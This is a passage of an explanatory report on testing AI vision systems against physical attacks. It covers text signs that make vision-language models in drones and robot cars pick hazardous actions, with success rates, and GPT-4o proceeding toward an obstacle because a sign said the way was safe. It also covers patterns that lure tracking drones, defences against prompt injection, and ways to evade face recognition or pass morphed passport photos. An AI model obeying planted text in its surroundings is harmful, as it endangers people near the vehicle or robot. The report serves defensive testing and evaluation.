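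The targets were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, two general-purpose models that are now dated. In one task, a drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing while the sign lay on a crowded one. In another, a drone searching for a police car had to reject an ordinary car labelled as one. The third task was to choose a driving command, for example at a crossing with pedestrians on it. The researchers also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car with an obstacle in front of it. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

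| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving command | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The first three rows come from still images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. The columns without a sign are needed for comparison because InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer even without one. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of wrong answers by only about 18 percentage points.

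All these rates are open-loop results, meaning they measure only the command the model chose. The study's closed-loop evidence comes from a flight simulator, where the drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs when a sign was present.

GPT-4o's stated reasons in the robot car test show how the attack works. Its output noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed, citing the sign as evidence that the way was safe.

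The wording mattered more than the appearance. In the roof task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. In the police car task, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 86.5% of the time. The attack also worked in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English. Burbano and colleagues report no changes by any maker and discuss defences only as future work.

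Newer tests suggest that better models remain vulnerable. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks prepared without querying the target succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulation and over 80% of the time on a camera-equipped ground vehicle. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that larger ones were generally easier to mislead. Gemini 3 was among the most susceptible. A likely reason is that larger models read text in a scene more reliably. Burbano and colleagues give the same explanation for why their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5.

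Reading a sign and obeying it are separate steps, however. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed written notes in view of a sorting robot. They used 20 attack texts, three layouts and three ways of wording the user's command. The robot's model almost never went wrong unless its reasoning mentioned the note, but it often mentioned the note and carried on correctly. The attack success rate is therefore roughly:

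share of trials in which the model mentions the text × share of those in which it obeys

Suppose one model mentions the text in 90% of trials and obeys it in 20% of those, while another mentions it in 30% and obeys it in 60% of those. Both fail in 18% of trials. If an update improved the second model's vision so that it mentioned the text in 90% of trials, and it still obeyed in 60% of those, its failure rate would triple to 54%. A tester should therefore record both rates and repeat the test after every change of model.

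Live demonstrations have also involved robots that can hurt people. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a 2026 demonstration by VicOne, a vehicle and robot security company. VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When a researcher laid a flyer with enlarged words about combat over the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. Speech may also work. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which talking to a Unitree robot dog was enough to make it attack a person. Both demonstrations show that an attack can make a robot move, but because they were staged, they don't measure how often a robot on sale would fail.

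### An umbrella that draws in a drone

For comparison, many drones that follow a person use a tracker with no language model. The tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed a computed pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the pattern. The drone then flew closer, as if the person had moved away.

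An object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If a drone's tracker locks onto something a fraction r as tall as the person, the drone has to move from distance D to rD to restore the original box size. With r = 1/4, a drone that starts 12 metres away would stop at 3 metres. Some of the patterns contained smaller and smaller targets, so the box kept shrinking as the drone approached.

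With full knowledge of the tracker, these patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, although an experimenter carried the drone by hand to imitate its flight. The researchers also flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 60% of flights, within 6 m in 30%, no crashes |
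| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

Nine metres is within range of a net gun, which the researchers used to capture the DJI Mini 4 Pro. Ten flights are too few to rule out crashes for that model. Only one of the printed patterns fooled the commercial drones. It looked a little like a standing person and had transferred best between research trackers, though its average score there was 18.2%. Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers but report no fixes.

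The attacker may be the person the drone is following, and may want to be left alone. Xie and colleagues point out that someone could use the umbrella against a stalker's drone as well as the police's.

### Written instructions compared with computed patterns

Planted text usually requires less skill than a computed pattern, but people can read it.

| | Text in a message or invitation | Readable sign | Computed pattern |
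|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Clear writing and some knowledge of the assistant's functions | Clear writing; trial and error helps | Machine learning |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Printing, and perhaps test queries | Computing, a surrogate model and printing |
| Visibility | The user may notice an odd title but overlook a long description | Anyone who knows the language can read it | People can see it but not tell what it does |
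| Effect on other models | Often needs rewording for another assistant | Often works, at varying rates | Often fails on unfamiliar models |

Burbano and colleagues also tried a pixel-level patch on the roof task, with full knowledge of the target model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the signs, because the patch tests used a different model, LLaVA. Full knowledge of InternVL2.5's internals did not make the signs noticeably more effective, which suggests that keeping a model secret offers little protection against written instructions.

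A computed pattern is easier to pass off as decoration than a sign with orders for a drone. A guard who finds the sign can see what it is for and take it down. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9% found the umbrella pattern suspicious.

### Three protections and their limits

Developers can separate data from instructions by labelling outside text, training the model to ignore instructions in it, or using a second model as a filter. All of these depend on a model judging text correctly, and innocuous wording like Miggo's can defeat that judgement. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If a filter catches 90% of planted messages and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten.

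Removing all text from camera images would stop attacks that use signs, but it would also make the robot less useful. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs, which a vehicle could no longer read. They also consider accepting instructions only from known people. This can work in a household but not on a public street, where a vehicle has to respond to strangers.

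Nassi and colleagues suggest planning each task twice, once with the outside material and once without it, and checking with the user when the two plans differ. This would catch a calendar entry that makes the system open a window. It would also raise many false alarms, because outside material is often supposed to change the plan, as when a holiday entry leads the system to turn down the heating.

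Designers can restrict what a model is able to do, such as by giving it no control over windows, so that an attacker cannot use it to open them. They can also block it from operating devices just after it has read outside material. These limits are stronger than a filter because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model outputs. They fail when the system's job requires an action that can also cause harm. For example, a drone must be able to land in an emergency, but a rule that permits landing does not ensure that it chooses an empty roof.

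An assistant can also gain more access than its designer expects by opening other apps. In the Gemini study, the assistant opened Zoom and a web browser on Android phones, and could then use the camera and internet connection because those apps already had permission. An audit should therefore cover everything the assistant can start, as well as its own functions.

A separate safety system can enforce physical limits. An independent distance sensor that cuts the motors would have stopped the robot car, regardless of the instructions on the sign. A minimum distance could also stop a following drone from hitting someone. This is the only one of the three protections that suits the umbrella attack, because that attack contains no instructions. But an attacker may be able to deceive the distance sensor too, and the sensor cannot help a drone identify which car belongs to the police.

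For device control, Google chose to have the system ask a person before it takes a physical action. This protection suits slow actions at home, but it works poorly if the system asks so often that people approve out of habit. The question can also mislead if the deceived model writes it. Ordinary software should therefore write the question and name the device, the action and the message that prompted the action.

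There is often no time for a vehicle or drone to ask the user. At 30 mph, a car travels about 40 metres in the three seconds a person might take to answer. Nassi and colleagues also propose a countdown with a cancel button, but they leave it out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

The best arrangement for a building is to put fixed limits on every device and require human confirmation only for the few actions that could endanger people or let someone in. A robot or drone in a public place needs limits that work without human intervention, and the tester should check them while the model is already following the attacker's orders.

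### Industrial plants, power grids and traffic control

The best-known attacks on infrastructure were ordinary intrusions that did not rely on deceiving an AI model. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the controllers of uranium centrifuges in Iran while operators saw normal readings. In December 2015, intruders with stolen passwords opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Malware caused a shorter power cut in Kyiv a year later, and in 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In a 2014 study, University of Michigan researchers took over real traffic lights through an unencrypted radio network, with the road agency's permission.

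These cases are too old, and the public record of AI crime is too patchy, to show how often attackers now target models in such places.

To classify a newer incident, an investigator needs to know whether a trained model's output steered the equipment and whether the attacker changed that output by changing the model's input. If an intruder uses a chatbot to write malware and then takes over a controller, AI is only the attacker's tool and the incident is an ordinary intrusion. Robots can also be vulnerable to ordinary intrusions. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two software flaws that each gave an attacker full control of a humanoid robot, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The attacker did not need to deceive the robot's model, so protections against prompt injection would not have helped.

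A plant is vulnerable to prompt injection when its operator lets a language model both read outside material, such as maintenance requests or suppliers' emails, and change settings. The operator should list every setting the model can change and check that a controller outside the model keeps each one within a safe range. These limits may not be enough, because several permitted changes can be dangerous in combination.

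## Testing face recognition against disguises, masks and printed patterns

To deceive a face matcher, an attacker has to change the similarity score it computes from two face templates, usually by changing how a face looks to the camera.

### Lowering or raising a similarity score

Many face matchers use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two templates, a and b:

s(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

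The score is 1 if the templates point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Let F(x) be the template that model F computes from the attacker's image x, and let δ be the change made by glasses, paint or another disguise. The attacker's own stored template is r, and τ is the match threshold. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to:

minimise s(F(x + δ), r), and succeeds when the score falls below τ

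In an impersonation attack, where v is the victim's stored template, the attacker tries to:

maximise s(F(x + δ), v), and succeeds when the score reaches τ

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging, because almost any large change to the face moves its template away from the attacker's stored template r, while very few changes move it towards the victim's template v. Suppose the attacker normally scores 0.7 against r and about 0 against v, and the threshold is 0.4. If a disguise turns the template of the attacker's face by 56 degrees in a random direction, the score against r drops to about 0.39, just below the threshold, and the dodge succeeds. The impersonation fails because the score against v stays near 0. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given template.

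The threshold can widen or reverse this difference. At τ = 0.6, the same attacker needs to lose just over 0.1 to dodge but gain 0.6 to impersonate. At a very lax threshold of 0.1, the attacker needs to lose just over 0.6 to dodge but gain only 0.1 to impersonate.

### The printed glasses of 2016

In 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, showed that printed spectacle frames could help a wearer evade recognition or be mistaken for someone else. When the researchers could alter every pixel of the face in a digital photograph, they always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, enough to hide such a small change. They therefore confined the change to the frames, about 6.5% of the image, and computed a pattern that worked on average across many photographs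 of the wearer. A printed pair cost about $0.22.

The three wearers, all members of the research team, stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. The researchers had full knowledge of the two models, which they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people, including the wearers. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack worked. For the last column, the model also had to assign the target a minimum probability.

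| Model and wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, wearer A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people, wearer B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people, wearer C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people, wearer A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people, wearer B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people, wearer C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C never managed to dodge the 10-person model with the ordinary frames, and needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. C was the only person in that model's training photographs who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with C.

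Both models matched each face to a name on a short list, so without a minimum probability, an impersonation succeeded whenever the target's name scored highest. Adding a minimum lowered the success rate in four of the six cases. The models are now a decade old, so these rates are only of historical interest. The experiment showed that a wearable pattern can fool face recognition, and that success depends heavily on who wears it and whom they imitate.

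### Five tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have used a wider range of methods. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used a patch on the forehead. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) displayed patterns on a phone held near the mouth, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used paint on people's faces. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used a nearby coil to disturb a phone's camera. *Ghost Attack*, by the same two researchers, used a sheet of glass to reflect a second face into the camera's view.

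| Test | Published | Faces | Lighting | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead patch | September 2025 | 10 people walking towards a camera | Indoor light and daylight | Two research models |
| Phone screen | March 2026 | 5 people | Not reported | One commercial online service, one research model, one commercial camera |
| Face paint | March 2026 | 20 people in five poses | Good and constant | Ten research models |
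| Interference | July 2026 | 50 photographs on a laptop | Laptop screen | Six research models, one commercial matcher |
| Reflection | October 2026 | 100 photographs on a laptop | Laptop screen in a daylit room | Five research models |

Only the phone-screen test formally measured an attack by live people on a commercial product.

Kaznacheev and colleagues developed a single forehead patch for all faces by trial and error, using about 10,000 similarity scores from a research model called ArcFace. They then tried it on FaceNet, which they had not used to develop the patch. In videos of the ten volunteers wearing it, ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

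Much of the patch's effect on FaceNet may come from covering the forehead with something face-like, rather than from good transfer. In a digital test in the same study, using photographs from a standard collection, the computed patch defeated FaceNet 86.4% of the time, and a piece of another person's forehead did so 68.2% of the time. ArcFace was harder to fool by such simple means. The piece of forehead worked on it 5.7% of the time and a grey rectangle 2.3%, against 80.7% for the computed patch. The researchers report no such controls for the live volunteers.

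**Phone screen.** Leonenkova and colleagues computed their patterns to lower the combined similarity score on three research models, and relied on the patterns also working against the commercial camera. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48% of trials with one version of the method and 56% with another. Three earlier types of pattern, shown on a phone in the same way, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The researchers report that a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, but give no figures. Each method had 125 trials, all with the same five people, so the rates could be quite different for others.

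For the commercial online service Face++, the study reports only average similarity, which the new patterns lowered to between 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier ones. Without the service's threshold, nobody can tell whether this small difference prevented any matches. The researchers informed the camera's maker but did not test its own defences. A guard would probably notice someone holding a lit phone against their chin.

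**Face paint.** Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for stripes and chevrons simple enough to paint by hand and effective on any face. They took 1,120 photographs of volunteers and measured how accurately ten models recognised pairs of photographs as the same person. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best computed pattern. In an earlier simulation, which used an image generator to add the same pattern to faces, accuracy fell to 26.2%, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the effect.

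Accuracy also varied widely between models. With the best pattern, one version of FaceNet was right only 48.7% of the time, while five of the ten models stayed above 90%. Each person's photographs were all taken on one day, with consistent lighting and high image quality, which made recognition easier than it would be on a street. Several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint, but the study gives no count.

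**Electromagnetic interference.** The interference produced coloured vertical lines in the phone's images. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that, at thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rate rose from 0.7% to 100% with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and from zero to 22% with VeriLook, a commercial face matcher. The rate rose by only about two percentage points with three other face models, and two large ones made no errors with or without interference. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence of how face recognition products would perform.

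The zeros are also weak evidence. The researchers compared each video frame with other frames from the same clip, whereas a phone compares a new image with a template it stored earlier, when there was no interference. They also set the thresholds using only 1,225 comparisons between different people, so a false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one comparison. The coil was within a few centimetres of the phone, so the test does not apply to an attacker across the room.

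**Reflected image.** The reflection was mainly an attempt at impersonation, and it rarely worked. The five matchers in *Ghost Attack* were first set to a false match rate of 5%, at which one in 20 comparisons between strangers produces a match even without an attack. They accepted the intended target in 0.5% to 9.3% of frames. The highest overall acceptance rate, 32.75% for ArcFace, consists mostly of matches with a third person who appeared in neither image. With a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace never accepted the intended target, and the highest rate for any matcher was 7.3%.

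### Liveness checks and their two error rates

Anyone can find photographs of most people's faces, so a face cannot work like a secret password. In *Challenges in Biometrics*, Schuckers (2026) cites a 2001 line by Denning, "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts," and separates the comparison from the liveness decision. The comparison tests whether the sample matches the stored reference, and the liveness decision tests whether the sample comes from a live person.

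A passive liveness check looks for signs of a fake in an ordinary image or video, such as the edge of a sheet of paper. An active check asks the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add hardware that measures depth, uses near-infrared light or flashes lights at the face. These checks mainly defend against presentation attacks, and injected video needs separate tests.

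The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for such checks:

attacks missed = attacks classified as genuine / all attacks

genuine users refused = genuine attempts classified as attacks / all genuine attempts

The standard calls them the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Making a check stricter lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. If a supplier quotes only one rate, the buyer can conclude very little from it, because a check that rejects everyone would have an APCER of zero.

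A large public test by NIST shows how much these rates depend on the type of attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. They named only the types of attack that several developers could detect well. The table gives the best result by any algorithm on still images when the attacker's aim was impersonation:

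| Attack | Attacks missed, with 1% of genuine users refused | Genuine users refused, with 1% of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

No single algorithm achieved all these results, so a buyer of any one product should expect worse results overall. The zero miss rate for silicone masks comes from only 207 images. Even if these were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. Combining the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single one on every type of impersonation attack. The results date from 2023 and cannot be used to rate a current product, but the large gap between easy and hard attacks is a reason to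 ask for results on each type of attack separately.

Ngan and colleagues found that algorithms looking for impersonation generally did better than those looking for evasion, NIST's word for dodging recognition, even on the same attacks. The best algorithm looking for evasion missed 62% of type 4 attacks while refusing 1% of genuine users.

Liveness checks are inherently weak against glasses and face paint because the wearer is alive. The standard's definition of a presentation attack includes such disguises, but a check designed to detect paper, screens and masks may miss them. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity, describes earlier work in which 3D-printed coverings with computed patterns got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

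*Ghost Attack* shows why a liveness test needs a proper baseline. The three liveness detectors it tested passed between 89.75% and 95% of frames without any reflection as genuine, even though those frames showed a photograph on a laptop screen, which is itself a presentation attack. With the strongest reflection, they passed between 79.5% and 94.5%. Because the detectors were already failing without the reflection, the test cannot show that the reflection defeats a working liveness check.

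An impersonator has to get past both the liveness check and the matcher:

chance of success = chance of passing the liveness check × chance of a match among attacks that pass

If a type of mask passes the liveness check 13% of the time, and 30% of the attempts that pass also match the victim, 3.9% of all attempts succeed. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts then has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting retries can therefore improve security as much as using a better algorithm.

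### Paint, masks and cloaked photographs as privacy tools

People who want to avoid surveillance use the same principle as a criminal who dodges recognition, and testers can measure their success in the same way. Many systems store several photographs of a person, with templates r₁ to rₙ. To stay unrecognised, the person needs even the best match to fall below the threshold:

max s(F(x), rᵢ) < τ, taken over all n stored templates

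Face paint changes the new image, x. It offers little protection against the stronger current models in good conditions, judging by the evidence from Borsukiewicz and colleagues. They acknowledge that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity, and present their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. Face paint may work better where the matcher uses a strict threshold or receives poor images.

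An ordinary protective mask hides much of the face, but it is easy to detect. In NIST's 2023 test, the best algorithms detected all 1,209 images of masked people while refusing no more than 1% of genuine users. At a staffed border gate, an officer can ask the traveller to take the mask off. This is not possible with a street camera alone, so a mask can still be useful there if the law permits it.

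Image cloaking changes the stored templates instead. Researchers at the University of Chicago released the best-known program, Fawkes, in 2020, and it had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022. Users run it to make small changes to their photographs before posting them online. If a company collects these photographs to build a recognition system, the system learns a false template of the user and should then fail to match an ordinary photograph of them.

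Under this formula, a single uncloaked photograph among those stored may produce a match, however well the others are cloaked. Most adults already have uncloaked photographs online, some of them posted by other people. Tests of Fawkes against the recognition systems of its time gave mixed results. Version 1.0 dates from April 2021, so even the good results are weak evidence that it protects against today's models.

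A more fundamental objection is that the company can choose its model after the person has chosen a cloak, and the person cannot update the cloak once someone has copied the photograph. Suppose each new generation of models has an independent 20% chance of defeating the cloak. The chance that at least one of the first five generations defeats it is then 67%. The company can also get there sooner by running the public cloaking program on its own photographs and training a model to recognise the cloaked faces.

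Cloaking can still help someone who wants to stay out of a low-cost mass search for a year or two, and a company may never reprocess old photographs. It does little for a dissident whose government keeps everything. Face paint and patterned glasses have the same weakness whenever someone stores the footage, because they then have to work against every model that anyone later runs on it. At a live checkpoint, they have to work only once, against one model.

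Wei and colleagues argue that a privacy tool should prevent a concealed face from matching either its owner or anyone else. Some dodging tests, including the one with printed glasses, count it as a success when the system identifies the wearer as another person. In a police watchlist search, that mistake could send officers to an innocent person's home.

### How to design a fair test

A fair test uses the operator's own threshold for both impersonation and dodging. Otherwise a supplier can test impersonation at a strict threshold and dodging at a lax one, making the product look strong against both. The tester should also report the false match and false non-match rates at that threshold, since a matcher may resist impersonation only because it often rejects genuine users too. In the reflection test, the MagFace model accepted the attacker as the intended target in less than 1% of frames,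 but it also failed to match 14.8% of genuine pairs when there was no attack.

The volunteers should enrol without a disguise and return on another day, since same-day photographs make a matcher look harder to dodge than it is. They should vary in age, sex and skin colour, and some should normally wear glasses. The test should cover the lighting, distances and head movements expected in use. The number of people matters more than the number of photographs. If none of 20 volunteers dodges the system, the true share of people who could may still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, even if each volunteer posed for 50 pictures.

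As with vehicles, each computed pattern needs to be compared with two controls, no disguise and a plain or random disguise of the same size. In the face-paint test, the best computed pattern produced errors in 19.8% of comparisons, a random pattern in 5.1% and bare faces in 0.5%. About 15 percentage points of the error therefore came from computing the pattern instead of choosing it at random. An operator who wants to know whether disguised people get through needs the 19.8% figure, while a developer can use the 15-point difference to estimate how much a defence against computed patterns could help.

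Tests should count attempts as the real system does. If a disguise fools a matcher in 65% of frames, but a street camera needs to recognise the wearer in only one of ten independent frames, the wearer escapes recognition 1.3% of the time. In impersonation, needing only one matching frame helps the attacker. In the reflection test, one of the stronger matchers matched the attacker to the target in 9.3% of frames, but did so at least once in 27% of videos. A supplier who reports only the per-frame rate makes that matcher look about three times safer than it would be in a system that accepts a person on a single frame.

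The tester also has to decide in advance what to do with images in which the system finds no face. At a locked door, the attacker stays out, but when a camera is searching a crowd for wanted people, the attacker has avoided recognition. Excluding such images from the results of a crowd-search test would therefore hide some of the system's failures.

Several other testing shortcuts can make a weak system look safe. An attack designed on a poor surrogate for the matcher will look weaker than it could be, so at least one attack should use full knowledge of the matcher itself. Developers can tune a product to known attacks, so the tester should keep some types of attack secret, as NIST did. Averages can hide the most successful attacks. The six impersonation rates for the 2016 glasses average 68%, but two were 16% and the other four were at least 88%. An attacker can choose the disguise and often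 the victim, so the worst result for any type of attack should decide whether the system passes.

Poor measures can also exaggerate a danger. In the interference study, Fitzsimmons and Czajka counted the attack as successful for every person whose error rate rose at all. For one model, at a false match rate of 1%, this gave a success rate of 54%, even though the model's overall false non-match rate fell slightly, from 7.6% to 7.1%. A buyer should ask how many people the system wrongly accepted or failed to recognise, with and without the attack.

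## Testing identity checks against blended photographs and injected video

A morph corrupts the stored photograph that later checks rely on, and an injection attack replaces the camera's video. Either attack can succeed even when the face matcher and the liveness check work as designed.

### Why one photograph can match two people

Let a and b be the face templates of two people, each scaled to length 1. If the people are unrelated, the templates are roughly at right angles and score about 0 against each other. The midpoint between them, also scaled to length 1, is:

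m = (a + b) / √2

The midpoint's similarity to both a and b is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it easily matches both people at a threshold of, say, 0.4. The scores are higher when the two people look somewhat alike. If their templates have a similarity of 0.2, the midpoint scores 0.77 against each.

The blend does not have to be even. If the second person contributes a share w, the similarity to that person is w / √(w² + (1 − w)²), which gives:

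| Share of first and second person | Similarity to first | Similarity to second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Uneven blends matter because the passport applicant may have to resemble the photograph in front of an official. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office pointed out that 30% of another person's facial features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. In the table, a 30% share scores just below the 0.4 threshold, but the score rises to 0.54 if the two people's templates have a similarity of 0.2. The comparison is rough because a share of facial features is not quite the same as a share of a template.

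Real morphs score lower than this for two reasons. Morphing software blends photographs, not templates, and the matcher's template of the blended photograph lies partly in directions that belong to neither person. The traveller's face at the border also differs from the photograph used in the blend, because of age, lighting and pose. Suppose the first effect multiplies the score by 0.8 and the second by 0.75. The morph then scores 0.707 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42, still just above the threshold, while an honest traveller, affected only by the second, scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would stop this morph, but it would also turn away more honest travellers with old or poor passport photographs.

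NIST's ongoing public test, *FATE MORPH*, measures the share of morphs that match both contributors when each matcher's threshold is set for a false match rate of 0.01%. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST showed that the miss rates of leading developers' matchers had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all (Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*). This may be because more accurate matchers are better at separating different people's faces, while a morph resembles both contributors. NIST hopes that matchers able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs.

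### Genuine passports with two owners

Research on blending faces dates from the early 2000s. *Visualizing landmark-based face morphing traces on digital images* credits Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni with re-examining it in 2014 as a threat to identity documents, in "The Magic Passport". Passports are vulnerable because most countries accept photographs that do not come from a trusted source, and printing a photograph hides many traces of manipulation.

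A passport issued with a blended photograph is genuine, so an inspection for forgery finds nothing wrong, and both people whose faces were blended can travel on it. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) describes how German activists obtained an authentic German passport in September 2018 by blending a photograph of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, with one of a member of their group.

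Criminals have used the method too. Busch cites a September 2021 Slovenian police report of more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport in 12 months. Albanian citizens had applied for Slovenian passports as part of a professional smuggling service that took travellers to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have found more than 1,000 morphed passports. Other accounts give a similar figure for Germany alone, so the European figure is only a rough indication.

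Nobody knows how common morphs are. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that an earlier survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries suggested detected cases were still few. According to Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work. These counts would therefore miss any morph good enough to avoid suspicion.

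### How well software and people detect morphs

Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, looking for traces of blending such as inconsistent skin texture or unnatural edges around the irises and nostrils. A passport office can use one on a new application. Differential detectors also need a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. Busch (2026), in *EINSTEIN Project*, describes a design that turns each photograph into a template of 512 numbers, combines the two templates and uses a trained classifier to detect whether the pair includes a morph.

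In August 2025 NIST summarised the best results so far:

| Detector | Morphs made with | Share of morphs caught, best cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image | Software the detector was trained on | Up to 100%, with 1% of genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
| Single-image | Unfamiliar software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | Various open and closed software | 72% to 90% |

The first row is therefore of little use unless the buyer knows which software the fraudsters will use. A supplier can get an excellent figure by testing its detector on the kind of morph it was trained on. NIST avoids this by keeping some test images and morphing methods secret. It has recently added two methods based on diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found morphs of this type the hardest to detect, according to Biometric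 Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

Ngan's May 2026 update reported similar results for differential detectors. One of the leading algorithms caught roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in 100. Ngan suggested running such software in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would also help show how common morphs are.

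The international standard ISO/IEC 20059 defines the two error rates. The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs that the detector misclassifies as genuine, and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine photographs that it misclassifies as morphs. NIST's summary table, last updated in January 2026, reports the MACER at a BSCER of 0.3%. A supplier's result at a BSCER of 1% will look better than the same detector's result in that table, because a detector allowed to flag more genuine photographs also catches more morphs.

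The standard also includes a measure for face matchers, called morphing attack potential. Testers compare each morph with several live photographs of its contributors on several recognition systems, and count how many photographs match on how many systems. A morph that matches most photographs on most systems is a much greater threat than one that matches a single photograph on one system. The number of systems matters because a border agency can't choose which matcher other countries use.

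People are poor at spotting morphs. In one study, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of 50/50 blends as photographs of the fraudster, and teaching them about morphs helped only slightly. EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026) cites research with more than 570 participants in which border guards were right 64.7% of the time when comparing two photographs, and face comparison experts 72.6%. The consortium, which develops detectors itself, concludes too broadly that software does much better than people. A single-image detector may miss most morphs made with software unfamiliar to it. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde recommends giving the job to people with a rare natural talent for comparing unfamiliar faces.

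### What to do when a detector flags a photograph

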